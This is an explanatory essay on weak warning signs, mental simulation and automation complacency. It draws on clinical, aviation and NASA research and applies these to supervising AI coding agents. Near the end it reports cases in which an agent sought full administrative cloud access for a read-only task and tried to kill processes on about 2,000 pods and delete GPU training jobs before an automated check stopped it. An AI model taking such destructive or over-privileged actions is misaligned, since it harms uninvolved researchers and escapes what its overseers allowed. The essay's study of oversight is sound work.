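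The base rate matters as much as the sign. If 1 run in 20 is faulty, as might be true just after a major software change, the same sign with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of a fault to 51%. A supervisor who is quicker than usual to suspect a fault on the first day of a new release is therefore reasoning well.

A 2% chance of a fault is often enough to justify checking the log, but whether it justifies halting the system depends on the consequences of stopping and of carrying on.

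### Doctors' gut feelings

Some of the best measurements of expert unease come from studies of doctors who see sick children. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) analysed records of 3,890 children who had seen a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium, for an acute illness.

At the end of each consultation, before any test results or referral, the doctors recorded their clinical impression of whether the illness seemed serious, given the child's history, appearance and examination. They also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. The researchers then found out which children had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection.

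The doctors' clinical impression was reassuring for 3,369 children, but six of these turned out to have a serious infection.

| | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

Doctors had the gut feeling about two of the six children whose serious infections the ordinary assessment missed (33%), and about 44 of the children without a serious infection (1.3%). This gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, and the feeling raised the chance of a serious infection from about 0.2% to just over 4%. Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two of the missed infections, but would also have meant acting on 44 false alarms.

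The ratio of 25.5 depends heavily on those two children. It would have halved if a doctor had not had a gut feeling about one of them, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Among all 3,890 children, doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of the 21 with a serious infection and 107 of the rest, for a ratio of 22.4. This ratio is more reliable, but it includes children who already seemed seriously ill. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have affected who was admitted.

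Doctors were more likely to have the gut feeling when a child was drowsy, did not laugh or breathed abnormally. The feeling was also closely tied to the parents' concern. When parents said that the illness was different from earlier ones, the odds that the doctor would have a gut feeling were about 36 times as high, after adjustment for other features. A doctor who treats the parents' worry and their own gut feeling as separate signs is therefore probably counting some of the same evidence twice.

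Experience did not make the feeling more accurate. Senior doctors had it less often, perhaps because they had learned to include the cues that prompted it in their normal assessment. This fits badly with the popular idea that only veterans can use intuition.

Other studies have been less encouraging. In *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children in England with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians with a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital. But after adjustment for other factors, the feeling did not predict which children would come back with signs that they had got worse. This may be partly because the treatment worked and partly because the adjustment removed the effect of the symptoms that had caused the feeling. *Value of parental concern and clinician's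 gut feeling* found that gut feeling had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infections, especially when it came from doctors still in training. The opposite feeling, that the child had nothing serious, did predict the absence of such an infection.

A likelihood ratio above 20 is therefore probably near the top of what to expect from a doctor's unease.

### Nurses' worry

Hospital nurses spend more time with each patient than doctors do, and many hospitals accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that staff use this worry to escalate care when other clinical markers do not show that the patient is deteriorating, though it isn't always clear what "worry" means.

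*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, grouped 37 signs and symptoms behind nurses' worry into 10 general indicators. Nurses often said they had worried before a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, changed. But the evidence was retrospective, so hindsight may have sharpened their memories.

*Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by having nurses record their worry as they worked. The nurses also scored nine indicators, including changes in breathing, agitation, pain and a recovery that was not going as expected. According to *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), Douw and colleagues concluded that the score improved on criteria based only on vital signs. Anyone could observe some of these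 indicators, so the improvement does not come from intuition alone.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues measured nurses' worry by itself in four wards at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Nurses scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of the shift and updated the score if their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse believed the patient was deteriorating. The researchers collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts, each being one patient during one nursing shift.

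| Nurse's score | Risk of transfer to intensive care | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.15% per day | – |
| 3 or 4 | 2.6% per day | 17.8 |
| 4 | 5.8% per day | 40.4 |

The middle row is close to the worked example above, with a rare event, a ratio near 20 and a final probability of 2% to 3%. More than 97% of these worries did not lead to a transfer, but the rate of false alarms depends a great deal on what counts as a fault. Reviewers who did not know the nurses' scores examined 492 cases in which a nurse had suspected deterioration, and judged that the patient had been deteriorating in 77% of them. Most of these patients never needed intensive care, possibly because the nurse had called someone. The reviewers had access to the medical record, so hindsight could have influenced them.

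Nurses with less than a year's experience were right less often than the others, with reviewers confirming 68% of their suspicions compared with 79%.

What worry added to vital signs is less clear. Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that it predicted transfers more accurately than most published early warning scores, which combine vital signs and other measurements. But they did not test such a score on the same patients, and the nurses could see the vital signs when they made their judgement. Worry may also have helped cause some of the transfers it predicted, because nurses who rated their worry 3 or 4 nearly always contacted a doctor or another clinician.

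### Rare faults are easier to miss

How people respond to a sign depends on how rare faults are, which the arithmetic so far has ignored. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect.

Evans and colleagues tested whether working radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal workload of a hospital screening service. Cancer stayed rare, rising from about 0.3% to about 1% of images. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where they knew they were in a study and half the images showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

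All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, but one might expect radiologists to try harder when they think a real patient is at risk, which would have produced the opposite result.

Rarity seems mainly to make people want more evidence before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found this shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers' sensitivity (d′), or how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

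This shift is partly sensible, because the same impression is less likely to indicate a fault when faults are rare, as Bayes' rule implies. The shift becomes a problem when missing a fault does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

Some of the misses may be hasty responses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) greatly reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the low-prevalence effect has generally proved hard to remove. Training does not prevent it either. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found it in people who had just learned to screen luggage.

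Kahneman and Klein thought that people need quick, clear feedback to develop good intuition, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift towards saying that nothing was there. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Without feedback, people in some tasks can instead stretch a category to include milder cases as examples of it become rarer. A supervisor who seldom learns whether their suspicions were right could therefore become either less or more inclined to see problems.

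### When harmless deviations become normal

Signs can also stop causing concern after everyone has noticed them. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argues that the Challenger disaster resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

NASA's engineers knew about the damage to the O-rings and assessed it repeatedly. After a flight with damage, the next flight often had less or none, which convinced them they had fixed the problem. When the damage went beyond what they had come to accept, they thought the circumstances were too unusual to happen again. Eventually, damage became so frequent that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the damage did not threaten the flight.

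The shuttle's 24 launches without a failure before Challenger was lost were only weak evidence that it was safe. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would still happen about 38% of the time (0.96 to the 24th power). That record is therefore less than three times as likely for a shuttle that never fails as for one that fails, on average, once in 25 launches.

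NASA had a formal four-level review to catch such errors, but Vaughan found that the upper levels depended on the project groups for their information and analysis. Each level passed the same evidence and conclusions up to the next, so the four approvals, like the related signs in the worked example, provided little more assurance than one.

People have to discount some deviations, because a sign that keeps appearing in sound runs is weaker evidence of a fault, but it is hard to tell when this is justified. A team that can explain why a deviation is harmless has much better grounds for discounting it than a team that has only seen it do no harm so far. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that neither NASA nor its contractor understood why the O-ring anomalies were happening, and that lack of understanding was a clue available before the accident.

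### The cost of taking every sign seriously

An organisation that investigated every weak signal would have no time for anything else. The shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so stopping for each one would have grounded it permanently. NASA did halt flights for clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct. But according to Vaughan, its schedule and resources left no room for thorough analysis of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. In medicine, Van den Bruel and colleagues warn that referring every child who gives an inexperienced clinician a bad feeling could cause many unnecessary hospital visits.

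In the worked example, a supervisor would have to investigate about 51 signs to find one fault. That would take more than a working week if each investigation took an hour, but a little over four hours if each took five minutes. Many organisations would happily spend four hours to avoid a serious failure.

So it makes sense to match the response to the strength of the sign. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that a gut feeling always lead to a full examination, advice from someone more experienced, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for. None of these requires the doctor to be sure, and only some children will need to go to hospital.

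The objection applies more to long lists of warning signs than to a trained person's unease, because a trained person has already ignored most of what they saw. In Flanders, doctors had a gut feeling that something was wrong with only 1 in 73 of the children who otherwise seemed fine. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses contacted another clinician about once every 23 patient-shifts. Those rates are manageable, but they come from people who had learned what a healthy child or a recovering patient looks like, and a new supervisor might find far more things strange.

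### Weak signals in an AI agent's work

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code sessions give a rough likelihood ratio for signs of trouble in work with AI agents. Among users with at least an intermediate grasp of the task, 8% to 9% of all sessions ended without even partial success, compared with 19% to 20% of sessions that showed signs of trouble. The odds of failure were therefore two to three times as high after signs of trouble. For novices, the failure rate rose from 23% to 40%, so the odds a little more than doubled.

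An agent hitting an error or repeatedly retrying the same step is a weak signal. It should make a supervisor look more closely, but most such sessions still achieve something. That estimate is crude because it rests on a model's ratings, and it doesn't account for silent defects.

For those, the supervisor has to look for signs that would be more common in faulty work than in sound work. A neat, confident summary from the agent probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Better signs might be a change to a file unrelated to the task, a difficult job finished suspiciously quickly, or an edit to a test that had been failing. All of these can be innocent, since sometimes, for example, the test really was wrong. To find out how informative each sign is, a team would have to record how often it appears in sound work and in work that later proved faulty.

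Signs from the same agent are also closely related. If it has misunderstood the task, the misunderstanding may appear in its summary, its code comments and the tests it wrote, in which case all three together are little more reassuring than one. A second agent built on the same model may share the mistake. A test that someone wrote before the agent started, or a check by a person who has not read the agent's explanation, is more independent.

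Familiarity can make these signs seem weaker, as it did at NASA. Suppose an agent keeps editing a configuration file it was not asked to touch, and a developer has approved the change ten times without harm. That is some evidence that the edits are safe, but if 1 in 15 of them caused a serious fault, ten in a row would still be harmless about half the time.

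## How experts anticipate downstream consequences

A developer who has approved ten edits to the same configuration file can also ask which programs read that file and what they will do with the new setting. If a program reads the file only when it restarts, the earlier edits may not have taken effect yet, so the lack of problems so far is very little evidence that they are safe. Experienced people answer such questions by imagining the action and tracing its effects. Drivers do this measurably well when consequences arrive within seconds, but even very able people do it badly when effects are delayed or build up.

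### Mental simulation

Some of the fire commanders whom Klein studied checked a plan by imagining themselves carrying it out. Psychologists call this mental simulation. A supervisor can do the same with an action that a machine proposes:

1. Establish the present state of the system, including anything already under way.
2. Apply the action and work out its direct result.
3. Trace what depends on that result, such as other programs, equipment or people, and what each of them will do.
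4. Look for the step at which the story fails.

A supervisor's story of what an action will lead to can fail because it ends in harm, or because at some point the supervisor has no idea what happens next. If they don't know what happens next, they should find out before going ahead.

When an airliner's crew receives a new landing runway during the descent, the flight management computer already holds a route with altitude limits at certain points. The direct result of entering the new runway is a changed final approach. But the altitude limits also depend on the runway, and some of these computers delete all of them when it changes because they may no longer be right. Wesley Olson, a US Air Force major who studied how pilots work with automation, reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001) that pilots often miss the deletion because they do not expect it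 and so do not check for it. Nobody can anticipate a consequence like this without knowing how the computer works.

A simulation can also start from the wrong present state. In January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about three degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the number as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. The crew's input made sense for the mode they thought the autopilot was in. Knight Capital's technicians were also wrong about what their servers would run once the new code was removed.

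Long stories are less reliable than short ones. If someone has a 90% chance of being right about each step, and the steps are independent, a six-step story has only a 53% chance of being right throughout. It is often better to replace some imagined steps with real checks, such as listing the files a command would delete or running the command on a copy.

### Anticipatory thinking

Mental simulation is part of a wider skill that *Anticipatory Thinking* (Klein, Snowden and Chew, 2011) defines as imagining how unexpected events may affect plans and practices. People use this skill when they suspect that the margin for error has become too small or that something has exposed a vulnerability. The paper treats it as sensemaking about the future.

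Futures Garden's *Anticipatory Thinking*, an unsigned web note based on a 2007 version of the paper, describes three forms:

- **Pattern matching.** The present situation resembles earlier ones, and the person remembers how those turned out. A firefighter who has seen similar smoke before may sense that a building is about to collapse.
- **Trajectory tracking.** The person watches which way things are moving and how fast. Someone trimming a sail reads the water and the clouds for what the wind will do in the next few minutes.
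- **Conditional thinking.** The person follows linked consequences, as a chess player does who sees that pushing a pawn will open the centre but weaken the king.

A supervisor of an AI agent could use all of these. They might recognise a type of clean-up command that once deleted too much, or notice that the agent requests wider permissions with each retry. Mental simulation, as described above, is mostly conditional thinking. Unlike pattern matching, it can be used for an action nobody has tried before, but it takes more time and more knowledge of how the parts connect.

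In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, a set of slides for the US National Academies, Klein (2018) distinguishes anticipatory thinking from forecasting. He argues that people use it to get ready to respond, so they focus on the events that would do the most harm, even when others are more likely. He therefore considers it misguided to evaluate intelligence analysts by the accuracy of their forecasts. This is reasonable, because someone who prepares for a disaster with a 1 in 50 chance will usually see no disaster and may still have been right to prepare. But the argument makes the skill hard to test, since a person who worried about everything could claim to have it. A fair test needs hazards that really develop and some penalty for reacting to everything.

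### Measuring anticipation in drivers

Road safety researchers have built tests of roughly this kind. In a hazard perception test, people watch video filmed from the driver's seat and respond as soon as they see a situation that could become dangerous, such as a car edging out of a side road. The earlier they respond, the better they score. Great Britain has included such a test in its driving theory exam since 2002. Candidates who click all the way through a clip get no points for it.

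In video tests of hazard perception, experienced drivers usually respond earlier than novices, although some studies have found no difference. The result probably depends heavily on which clips are used. Experience helps when a clip contains an early clue, such as a ball rolling into the road that a child may follow, but not when a pedestrian steps out without warning.

Hazard perception scores are modestly linked to crashes. Horswill, Hill and Wetton examined the test used in Queensland, Australia, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (2015). Drivers who failed it were about 25% more likely to crash in the following year, excluding crashes while parking or reversing and after adjustment for age, sex and how much they drove. This doesn't prove that anticipation prevented the crashes, because people who pass may also be more careful.

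In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program for Novice Teen Drivers* (2016), a study for the US road safety agency, Thomas and colleagues tested whether teaching new drivers to anticipate hazards prevents crashes. They recruited 5,251 Californians aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test, and gave some of them a short computer course on where hidden hazards may appear. Over the next year, the course made no overall difference to crashes. Trained young men had about 24% fewer crashes than untrained young men, but young women did not benefit. An effect found in only one half of the sample could easily be chance, so it is still uncertain whether such training prevents crashes.

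Drivers also have an easier task than many supervisors, because the hazards are in front of them and they find out within seconds whether they were right.

### Delay, feedback and accumulation

Consequences are harder to foresee when time passes between an action and its effect. They are harder still to foresee when that effect changes what people do next (feedback) or when something builds up because more flows in than out (accumulation).

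Ten servers each process 10 jobs an hour. Arrivals rise from 100 to 120 jobs an hour and stay there. After every hour in which the backlog grows, the operator orders two more servers, which take three hours to start.

| Hour | Jobs arriving | Servers working | Backlog at the end | Servers ordered at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 60 | 2 |
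| 4 | 120 | 10 | 80 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 12 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 120 | 14 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | 120 | 16 | 20 | 0 |
| 8 | 120 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve servers can keep up with 120 jobs an hour, and the operator had ordered enough to reach that number by the end of the first hour. But the backlog kept growing, so the operator kept ordering and ended up with 18. Each order was reasonable given the backlog on the screen, but the operator forgot about the servers that were already on their way.

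Many people are surprised that the backlog stays at 80 when the first two extra servers start in hour 5, because jobs then leave only as fast as they arrive. Clearing the backlog takes more capacity than keeping up with new jobs, but only for a few hours. If the operator then shuts servers down in the same way, with the same delay, they may remove too many, and the backlog will return.

John Sterman, a management scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measured this mistake with a board game about beer in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they ship beer down the chain and order more from the player above them, except the factory, which decides how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but cannot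 deliver costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight every week after that.

The players included MIT students and business executives. On average, their teams' costs were about ten times those of a well-tuned ordering rule that used only the information the players had. Players gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered it again and had far too much when it all arrived. Afterwards, many of them blamed the customers and imagined that demand had swung up and down, not recognising that they had caused the swings themselves.

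Accumulation confuses people even without any delay. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (2009), showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could read off when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were inside, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Many assumed the store was fullest when the most people were entering, or when the number entering exceeded the number leaving by the most. Cronin and colleagues found that poor graph reading, an unfamiliar setting or a lack of motivation did not explain the error.

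Even educated people, including some with strong technical training, can misjudge how a queue, a budget or a trading position will develop. It is safer for a supervisor to work it out on paper than to rely on intuition, with a line for actions already taken whose effects have yet to appear.

### Approving what a machine proposes

Many automated systems propose an action and wait for the operator to agree, which engineers call management by consent. This is meant to keep the operator in control, but it works only if the operator can foresee what the system is about to do.

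Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. The pilots flew eight descents, each with a different conflict, while responding to instructions, or clearances, from air traffic control. In some descents, the clearance set incompatible goals. In others, the aircraft's automation was about to carry out the clearance inappropriately. Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, explain that the study also examined time pressure and compared graphical displays with text displays.

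The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so did not block or correct the proposed action. They did particularly badly when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance. Of these conflicts, they were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected.

Extra actions are hard to catch because of how pilots monitor the automation. Olson explains that pilots in highly automated cockpits have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular readings that should confirm what they expect. If the aircraft does what they wanted and something else besides, as with the deleted altitude limits, every reading they check looks right.

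Olson and Sarter attributed the misses to poor feedback from the system combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting its behaviour. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error there, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected conflicts less well if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. The second finding is somewhat surprising, since one would expect people who distrust a machine to catch more of its mistakes. Perhaps these pilots knew less about how the automation worked, which would explain both the distrust and the missed conflicts. Whatever the reason, telling operators to be more suspicious is unlikely to be enough.

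The experiment may even overstate how well pilots notice conflicts. Every descent contained one, but conflicts are far rarer in ordinary flying, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Coding agents produce the same kind of conflict. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That role would have let the person read the bills, so a check that the task had worked would have passed. An automated check of the agent's actions caught the mismatch. The consequences of a single command are often hard to see, which may be one reason users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions.

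### An attempt to kill processes across 2,000 pods

The same August 2026 account describes a case with much larger stakes. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs that a computing cluster runs and manages as single units. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. An automated check stopped the commands before they ran.

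Anthropic doesn't explain what the agent was trying to achieve, so some of what follows illustrates how a supervisor could reason about such a command on any large cluster.

A command that ends processes matching a description ends all of them, so an agent trying to clear its own stuck processes may also end other people's. Before the command runs, a supervisor can ask for a list of the matching processes and their owners. If a task that concerned one job would affect 2,000 pods, that number is itself a warning sign.

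The expert next considers who and what depends on the affected processes. A training job spreads its work over many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so losing a few processes can halt the whole job. Researchers are waiting for its output. The cluster may also have software that restarts failed jobs, and restarting hundreds at once could overload the resources they share.

The queued deletions add a delay. A supervisor might see the first jobs fail and halt the agent, but the deletions would continue because another program is already working through the queue. To cancel them, the supervisor would have to know that the queue existed and take a separate action. A supervisor who overlooked the queue would be making the same mistake as the beer game players, who didn't account for the beer already in the pipeline.

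Whether anyone could undo the damage depends on what was saved. Restarting a process doesn't recover what it held only in memory. Training jobs usually save their progress periodically in files called checkpoints. If a job on 300 GPUs last saved its progress two hours ago, killing it wastes 600 GPU-hours plus the time to start again. If the deletions also removed the checkpoints, the team could lose the whole run.

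The extent of the mass kill is large on any reading, and the damage would probably have reached people who had nothing to do with the session. In a separate analysis, Anthropic had a model grade harmful actions from 0 to 10 by reach and reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file on your own machine is a 0, deleting rows from a company's live database is a 7, and leaking all its source code is a 10. Anthropic published no grade for the mass kill. It might have been an expensive interruption if there were recent checkpoints, but it could have been at least as bad as deleting the database rows if there weren't.

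The wording of a command is only part of what a supervisor needs to predict its consequences. For example, "git reset --hard" throws away changes that a programmer has not yet committed to the project's history. It can destroy a day's work, but if there are no uncommitted changes, no work is lost. Anthropic now gives its automated check the current state of the project before a command that could discard uncommitted work. A human supervisor needs the same information. If a prompt shows only the command, they have to guess its immediate effect before they can simulate what follows.

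Anthropic chose this incident as one of three examples of its own product succeeding. It illustrates well what a supervisor has to foresee, but nobody can use it to estimate how often agents attempt such actions or how often the check misses them.

### The premortem

People who have just agreed on a plan are often reluctant to look for its flaws. Klein devised the premortem to make it easier for them to do so. In his version of the exercise, reproduced in the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has been a complete and embarrassing disaster. Each team member independently writes down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all the reasons are recorded, and the person in charge uses the list to strengthen the plan. The exercise takes about an hour.

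The exercise assumes failure, so a person who names a weakness is helping with the task and can't be accused of disloyalty. In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software to help plan air campaigns. A previously silent member pointed out that it would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

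The experimental evidence for the premortem is more limited than its popularity suggests. Collins reviews that evidence critically in *The premortem*. Klein's 2007 article on the method cites one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein described this as an improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the experiment counted reasons without assessing their quality.

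Later experiments have looked mostly at confidence. Collins reports that Veinott and colleagues (2010) asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. After students suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who considered a university's response to a security breach. The drop was larger than the change among students who imagined that the plan had succeeded or did an unrelated task (d = 0.81, conventionally a large effect). In a second experiment with 43 students, working in groups made no significant difference. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who works alone with an agent, although a sample this small could easily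 miss a real difference.

Lowering confidence helps only people who were overconfident, so it matters more whether a premortem finds the right problems. The best evidence that it does comes from Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose study Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team learned either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming, then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying the serious problems that had surprised people in the real project behind the scenario. The result is encouraging, but it comes from about 20 teams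 and a single scenario.

A larger set of studies found that people who foresee failure don't necessarily act to prevent it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Doing a premortem lowered participants' confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But those who did one also tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and did no more than the others to improve their results. Spectators can't control much of what happens in a basketball game, so the finding may not fully apply to people who run a system. Still, a supervisor doing a premortem could easily list "the agent misunderstood the task" and leave out "I approved the command without checking what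 it would delete".

Snowden, Klein and colleagues saw a similar gap between awareness and action in an experiment with seven teams from military and homeland security agencies (described in a chapter of *Strategic Anticipation and RAHS*, 2008). In sessions of about three hours, the teams received a lot of information, some of it wrong, and had to work out what threat was coming. One technique the researchers tried was the "crystal ball" exercise, in which they told teams that their first assessment was incorrect and asked for other explanations. The teams then came up with ideas that were much closer to the truth, such as that the critical day was Singapore's National Day.

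Over the whole experiment, with several such techniques in use, five of the seven teams came to judge the situation slightly more accurately and the other two did worse. The effect on plans varied even more. After outsiders criticised their plans, two teams rewrote them to allow for surprises. Another team heard new ideas from a panel of senior experts but used none of them, and believed the panel had endorsed its plan. When the researchers questioned that team's members individually, they found that one had come fairly close to predicting how the scenario would end.

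## How working with automation weakens these skills

People learn to notice, judge and anticipate trouble mainly by doing a job themselves. Supervisors need the same skills, but these are harder to use and to keep when a machine does the job. During a session, supervisors' attention drifts because they rarely have to intervene. AI output may also lack the signs a human colleague would show when struggling. Over months, skills can fade without practice. These problems need different remedies, because a rested supervisor may still lack the skill to recognise a fault, and even a skilled, alert one can miss a fault that leaves no visible sign.

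### Attention during a session

Supervisors are complacent if they check an automated system less than its risks justify, usually because it has worked well so far. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. People may miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicts it. Someone is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of what the system is doing and need time to catch up before they can take over.

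Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how relying on automation affects people's ability to take over from it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from a computer adviser, which later failed. People who had left the decisions to the adviser understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once they were on their own.

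Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that complacency appears mostly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias, and neither practice nor instructions reliably remove them. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion piece, reports that classic flight-simulator studies recorded error rates of around 55% even when pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

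In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance while the system worked and worsened it when the system failed. The losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as AI agents routinely do.

In one simulator study, pilots' minds wandered more when automation did more of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying, about 12% when they moved the controls themselves but followed a computer's steering commands, and about 7% when they flew from the basic instruments alone. They knew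 that researchers were watching them, so pilots' minds may wander more on an ordinary long flight.

Operators can reasonably check a system less often if it rarely fails. The number of checks they make is therefore not enough to show that they are complacent. One also has to know how much checking the risk justified.

### Checking an agent's code and missing the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well people catch faults in an AI agent's work when nothing else reveals them. Thirty-six people each did six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible defect, with failed automatic checks and a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an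 unusual case.

Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the code would not return the correct balance of zero.

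Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one task with no usable data. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each task.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 | Missed |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 | Missed |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | Missed |
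| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 | Missed |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully | 4 | Missed |
| Found the defect through a targeted check and fixed it | 26 | Fixed |
| Found and fixed it another way, such as by reading the code | 2 | Fixed |

Most participants did extra checks, and few of the misses came from not checking at all. But the checks often could not have revealed the defect. Participants needed an idea of what could be wrong to choose a useful test, but some asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for.

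Participants rarely knew that they had missed anything. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 misses with valid ratings. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.12 when participants missed the silent defect and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a manager could learn almost nothing by asking them how sure they were.

The manager would have learned more by asking how thoroughly participants had checked, as long as each answer was compared with that person's usual answer. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on the repair. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether someone would find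 the defect.

Participants who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and the 57% is eight defects out of 14. Most participants were not experts, so the study provides little evidence of how senior engineers would perform.

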